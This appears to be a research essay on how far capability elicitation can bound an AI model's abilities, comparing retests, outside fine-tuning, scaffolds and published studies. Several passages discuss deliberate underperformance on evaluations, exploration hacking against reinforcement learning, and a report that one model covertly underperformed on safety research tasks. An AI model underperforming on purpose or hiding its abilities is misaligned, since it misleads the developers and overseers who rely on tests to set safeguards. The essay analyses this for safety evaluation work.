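An upper bound on a model's capability has to hold against a particular source of risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes what people might get out of a model from what the model might do when conditions in real use bring out behaviour the test did not.

In the human case, the developer can compare the testers with the attackers they stand in for. A team of a hundred full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than a lone attacker, and it can read the same published research. The bound may no longer hold once methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the test. Retesting works only while the developer controls the model, because once anyone can download it, the testers would have to stand in for the entire research community.

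The other case is harder. One approach is to prompt a version of the model that the developer has trained to comply with every request. A low score is then an upper bound only if three things are true:

- The developer has thought of all the plausible ways in which the model might underperform.
- The training has removed the ones that show up across many tasks, such as an aversion to harmful requests.
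- The ones that remain are unlikely.

Imitation is an easily missed source of error. A model trained on human writing may do a task the way a person would, even if it could do better by another method. Deliberate underperformance is a problem for the last assumption, because a model might underperform only on a few important tests that general training doesn't cover. This lowers scores consistently, so repeating the test doesn't average it out as it would random error.

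Redwood Research judged that the models of its time were not capable of such targeted underperformance. That judgement now looks out of date, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports it in one of the strongest public models. To detect underperformance, Redwood suggested looking for scores below the trend for models of that size, or for failures on problems easier than ones the model solves. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a developer who misses it may release a model with too few safeguards. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably correct underperformance. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that it could fail on models trained to underperform, although fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered the ability.

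### What task-specific fine-tuning assumes

Fine-tuning on the task in question supports a stronger bound on a model's capability because it should remove underperformance whatever the cause. This still assumes that a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, that training penalises this underperformance, and that the penalty is enough to remove it.

Each requirement can go unmet. Suppose a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and splits them evenly between the training and test sets. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test set, and training may never correct the problem. A larger random sample would make this less likely, but dangerous tasks are expensive to build.

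Training may also reward the wrong thing. A model trained on human demonstrations learns to work as people do, which can be worse than its own way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Agents trained to copy the humans might do worse. If a model is better than its demonstrators, or produces work that its graders can't evaluate, training won't necessarily bring out its full ability.

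Even with a good training signal, elicitation may fail because there are too few examples, as with the multiple-choice questions above. Some abilities might also arise without direct training. For example, a model that learned to adapt to new information over a few days might also be able to do so over a month, and developers might have no practical way to train it on a month-long task. Redwood Research thinks that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, and that tests on several very different kinds of planted underperformance would help a lot to answer it.

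An upper bound also requires tasks the model can't do. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. Better elicitation can't narrow that range, because the suite has too few tasks hard enough to show where the model starts to fail.

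## Estimating how much capability is latent

Experiments with planted abilities can rank elicitation techniques, but they don't show how much capability is latent in an ordinary model. Researchers have to infer that by comparing scores. They can retest an old model with techniques invented since its release, or compare its developer's scores with the best that outsiders get from the same parameters. They can also compare a model's scores on tasks it was trained on with reinforcement learning with its scores on messier ones, or compare the results of typical users or published studies with those of experts. Each comparison is also affected by other factors, such as help from a stronger model or differences between tasks. Ordinary test scores are usually a lower bound on capability. As Starace notes, METR treats its own published time horizons as lower bounds, because better elicitation can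 make a very large difference.

### Retesting an old model with later techniques

Meta released the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so anyone with enough chips can still train it further. Nous Research, which publishes fine-tuned open models, has done so twice. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its first version, released a month after Meta's model. That version solved 30.9% of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, while Meta's own post-trained version solved 36.0%.

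A year later, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, started from the same model and trained it to write out long reasoning. The new version scored 81.9% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 11.4% with it off. The fine-tuning took the equivalent of 16 days on 192 chips and used 56 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the roughly 15 trillion Meta had used for pre-training.

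Turning this gain into a compute-equivalent gain requires a curve of scores against training compute. The closest one comes from the MATH scores of Meta's three Llama 3.1 models in 2024, which were 8.9% at 8 billion parameters, 29.2% at 70 billion and 36.0% at 405 billion. Meta trained all three on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. If AIME scores rise with compute as MATH scores do, the formula Ho and Berg used for o1 then gives the slope b and the compute-equivalent gain.

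| Models used for the slope | b | Implied compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion to 70 billion | 1.53 | about 210× |
| 8 billion to 405 billion | 1.03 | about 3,000× |
| 70 billion to 405 billion | 0.40 | about 670 million× |

The curve bends too much to estimate the gain precisely, and the switch from MATH to AIME adds more error. Even the lowest figure implies a training run more than eight times larger than the one estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI warns that a very large gain can correspond to a training run that is only hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for it. Its own estimate of the gain for o1 was about 9× on science questions.

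Much of the 70-point gain probably wasn't latent in Llama. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote some of the training examples, so the fine-tuning was partly distillation. The fine-tuning took about 1.4×10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 34 times the estimate for training GPT-2, which is plenty for learning new skills. The AIME problems had also been public for more than a year. The 11.4% starting score comes from the fine-tuned model with its reasoning off, and may be lower than Meta's version would have scored in 2024.

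Other errors make estimates of latent capability too low. Few people still work on getting more out of 2024 models, so nobody knows how much the best techniques of late 2026 would improve Llama 3.1.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives some idea of how old a model could be and still succeed with better elicitation. The author asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a study in which two programs debate which digit an image shows, before a judge who sees only six of the image's pixels. Each model made three attempts, and the author checked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed, although the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

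All the models got the same task with no later techniques added, but their mistakes suggest how much such techniques could have helped. GPT-4.1 and o3 got most of the program right but made slips such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners. A second model reviewing the code might have caught that. GPT-4 implemented neither the judge nor the debate correctly, so a reviewer would have had to write most of the program. On this task, better elicitation could plausibly have made up for a gap of one model generation, but not two or three.

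### What outsiders get from the same parameters

Outsiders found little capability that developers had missed until someone invented a better technique. Of the two versions of Llama from 2024, Nous Research's beat Meta's on five of ten general benchmarks and lost on the other five, with differences from −5.1 to +3.4 points. Picking the better version for each benchmark would have raised Meta's average by only 1.2 points. METR's 2024 attempt to improve on OpenAI's GPT-4 produced a similarly modest gain of 8 points.

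*HERMES* (2025), which is unrelated to the Nous Research models, reports larger gains from formally checking steps of a model's reasoning while the model works. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Majority vote of five | With *HERMES* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.7% | 20.0% | 28.0% |
| o3-mini | 71.3% | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 66.7% |
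| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.3% | 58.7% | 74.7% |

The 25-point gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 is probably an overestimate. The model started below the much older o3-mini, even though it beat Gemini 3 on several benchmarks when given enough tokens, which suggests that it ran with little or no extended reasoning. DeepSeek could have raised the score by switching reasoning on. The 13-point gain for o3-mini, which always reasons before it answers, is a better guide, though on a 30-problem test it amounts to about four problems. On the easier MATH-500, o3-mini and the two DeepSeek models already scored above 95%, and none gained more than 1.6 points.

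Comparing a developer's score with the best outside result also favours lucky results, because many teams try and the highest score gets noticed. But outsiders can make a model look worse than it is. *Hermes* (2026), another unrelated project, let a small Qwen model spread its reasoning over several separate contexts. Before it was trained for this set-up, the model did substantially worse on every benchmark than with ordinary reasoning. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the extra room was useless, but the researchers then trained the model to use it.

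Outsiders can rarely fine-tune the strongest closed models freely, so this kind of evidence mostly comes from open models. Developers of closed models could run the same comparison by giving a second team the trained parameters and a fixed budget.

### Practised tasks and messy ones

No program can easily judge whether documentation is clear, so developers can't easily use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to write it well. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that models may therefore be much better at automatically scored tasks than at other work, which would lead testers to overestimate how useful the models are.

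The same difference can give a rough upper bound on latent capability. If reinforcement learning brings out most of what a model can do on the tasks it practises, one can make the deliberately generous assumption that the model could do equally well on messy tasks with enough elicitation.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) gives the most useful figures. In it, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had earlier predicted a factor of 4. METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's own range was a month to several years, assuming a budget for tokens and experiments similar to what a person would cost.

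On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, by contrast, Greenblatt thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The horizon on checkable software would then be 40 to 60 times the horizon on everyday company work. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about two years of progress. If the whole gap were latent capability, perfect elicitation today would make models as good at messy work as they would otherwise become in late 2028. Greenblatt considers a factor well above 100 plausible for the easiest tasks, which would raise this upper bound.

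Greenblatt doesn't think most of the difference is latent. On a checkable task, a model can write its own tests and keep correcting itself, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. On other work, its poor judgement limits what it can do, and it often can't recognise its mistakes. Checkability therefore helps both during training and while the model is working, and no prompt can make a messy task checkable.

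Greenblatt's own trials also suggest that ideas matter. In a scaffold Greenblatt wrote, models attempted two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. In the same scaffold, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress on a hard AI research task. That task was also easy to check, but the models were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's impressions, and the post doesn't identify the tasks.

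In the LessWrong discussion of Greenblatt's post, a commenter argued that such projects are easy to split up and delegate. Under a more careful definition, the horizon for them might be a few days or a week. Finishing a project made up of a thousand small jobs is evidence of stamina and good organisation, but not of an ability to handle a single problem that takes months.

The scaffold did matter on these large projects. Greenblatt found that basic scaffolds were not enough and concluded that better ones could still bring somewhat larger gains than expected. Better scaffolds show an advantage when a task would fill at least a third of the text the model can take in at once. That may be why scaffolds differed so little in the comparisons on software repair, where most tasks are much smaller.

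Some messy abilities need almost no elicitation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice when a distressed person mainly wanted someone to listen. Adding one instruction to reflect and not advise unless asked raised GPT-5's average by 3.5 points on a ten-point scale across 30 scenarios. The judge, a Claude model, had given GPT-5's ordinary replies unusually low marks, and the gain was less than half as large with other judges. GPT-5 clearly could hold back, but its developer's choices about default behaviour had made it do so less often. A hidden ability to do difficult research is different, and one shouldn't expect an instruction to reveal that too.

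### Published studies and ordinary users

Much of what doctors, lawyers and officials know about AI comes from academic studies. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, revised September) searched 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks. It compared the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the strongest model in each paper with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

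The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best score. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the gap equals about eight months of progress. It has been widening by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o was still the most common choice in papers from early 2026, and the strongest model in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 was GPT-3.5 or older.

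These figures depend on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18% of the papers available in full disclosed this. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the median gap to 3.8 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.5 points, or a little under three months. Researchers who report dates may choose their models more carefully, so the typical gap could be larger.

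The papers also reported little about elicitation. Only 21% of the full texts on models that can reason disclosed whether reasoning was on, and fewer than 6% of those on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to tools. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Readers of those abstracts can't tell whether a failure reflects the limits of current models or the settings used with an old one.

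To illustrate how omissions might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor started from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applied nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools and a good scaffold. The score fell to 9.9%. They estimated six of the steps from other comparisons, and the three measured steps each also changed the model, so the drop isn't a measured elicitation gap.

*Frontier Lag* is good evidence that the academic literature describes older and weaker systems than the best available, but much weaker evidence about how much latent capability any one model has. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study with a better model or better settings, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have used models further behind the frontier, but found no such pattern.

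Ordinary users also leave capability unused, but OpenAI's usage figures don't measure how good their results are. Researchers could estimate the unused capability directly by having experts and ordinary users attempt the same tasks with the same model.

Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several paraphrases of each question. Models answered substantially more questions correctly in at least one version than in the original wording. The gap was widest for middling models and smaller, but still present, for the strongest. As in *The Capability Frontier*, however, several versions also give a model more chances to guess correctly.

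### The overhang debate

In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", meaning abilities that nobody had yet found. He argued that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what the model could do, and that people would discover it over the following years (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI later used the same phrase to describe customers not using known features.

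Gabriel Alfour (2025), who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued in *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* that this is still the case. When GPT-3 came out, people knew only a few of the things it could do, and found the rest through better prompts, scaffolds and study of its internal workings. Companies now move on to the next model before fully exploring the current one, so Alfour expects many of each model's capabilities to remain undiscovered.

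Alfour is mostly concerned about safety rules. Many companies promise to stop or add protections when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability in tests. If the tests miss much of what a model can do, it may have passed that level long before. A pause in training wouldn't solve this, because people would keep finding new uses for existing models. Research to measure hidden capability also has a drawback, since a technique that gets more out of an old model will probably work on a new one.

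Several commenters disagreed. One guessed that the gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to bring out the abilities that are easiest to reach. The guess applied to tasks like those used in training, with similar compute per answer. The commenter accepted that messy tasks could be an exception, and that serious effort might make models considerably more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. Spending far more on inference might reveal what ordinary use would show 6 to 12 months later, but would often be too expensive to be practical.

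Another commenter asked for an example of something useful that current models could do but that nobody was eliciting. Alfour listed kinds of technique, such as prompting, fine-tuning and sampling, but no specific task. Alfour argued that a person in 2022 couldn't have named today's techniques either, so failing to think of an example proves little. That is a fair point about undiscovered techniques, but the same argument could be made about a model with no latent capability left. The commenters proposed a better test: whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if they were given the best elicitation now known.

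The retests above partly support both sides. Llama 3.1's jump on AIME shows that a model's best score can rise enormously after release, as Alfour would predict, even if some of that rise came from a stronger teacher model. But developers have since built long reasoning into their models, so outsiders can no longer uncover latent capability this way. Alfour wrote that there are still "massive returns" to an hour spent learning about prompts. That may be true for an inexperienced user, but scores on software repair differ little between scaffolds, which suggests that a competent tester of a strong coding model would gain much less.

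The commenters also disagreed about why models running a simulated shop or browsing the web make mistakes that they seldom make when programming. Some blamed a lack of elicitation, since Anthropic had put far more work into Claude's coding than into those tasks. Others thought models were simply worse at using graphical interfaces. More training would help under either explanation, so an improvement after training wouldn't show which one is right.

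The gap could grow even without new techniques if models become advanced enough to hide their abilities. If elicitation will eventually fail on such models, it may begin to fail gradually, with no clear sign of deception at first. This is more than a theoretical possibility, because GPT-6 Astra has already covertly underperformed on safety research. Such failures would affect the tests that matter most for safety before they affected ordinary benchmarks.

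### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI posted manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, which gives a success rate of about 9% with almost no human effort on each problem. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

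The Riemann hypothesis was proved in a different way. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude's approach to the proof. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so his guidance seems to have mattered more early on.

Both results show that AI can do mathematics that very few people expected so soon, but neither shows how much of the success came from better elicitation and how much from a stronger model. Measuring that would require scores from the same model at two elicitation budgets, and each result gives a score at only one. OpenAI's model was new, so its success could come from more training, better training or more computation before each answer. Using a single prompt requires little human labour but doesn't limit the number of tokens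 the model uses.

We can't tell from a single success on the Riemann hypothesis how much of the capability was latent, because we don't know how Claude would have done without Alpöge, or how an older Claude would have done with Alpöge. If the older model had also succeeded, much of the capability would have been latent for some time and needed the right person to elicit it. If only the newer model could do it, with or without help, training would explain the achievement.

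OpenAI's roughly 3,600 remaining problems would make a good test set. Mathematicians could guide the same model on a random sample, and any problem it then solved would count as latent capability at that budget. An older model could attempt the full set from the original prompts to measure the effect of newer training. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes another possible test set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions. Each question is usable only until someone publishes its answer, because later models may learn it in training.

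### Estimates by task and budget

The estimates below use different units and come from different models, so they can't be averaged into one figure.

| Task type | Elicitation budget | Estimated gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, 2024 | Outside fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B with methods of the time | −5 to +3 points | Only one outside team |
| Competition mathematics | A year of new techniques, fine-tuning on 0.4% as many tokens as pre-training, long answers | About 70 points | A stronger model wrote some of the examples |
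| Competition mathematics | Formal checking added to o3-mini, no training | About 13 points | Only 30 problems |
| Software repair | Another good scaffold for a strong model | Usually under 3 points | Little room for improvement on some tests |
| Messy company work | Enough to match cheaply checked software tasks | At most 40× to 60× in time horizon, or two years of progress | Counts real limitations as latent, and rests on one person's estimates |
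| Emotional support | One added instruction | 1.6 to 3.5 points out of 10 | Measures default behaviour more than skill |
| Applied tasks in published studies | The best public model instead of the one tested | 3.5 to 10.5 index points, or 3 to 8 months of progress | Measures the choice of model, not elicitation |
| Tasks in general | Far more compute per answer | 6 to 12 months of progress | A commenter's guess from 2025 |
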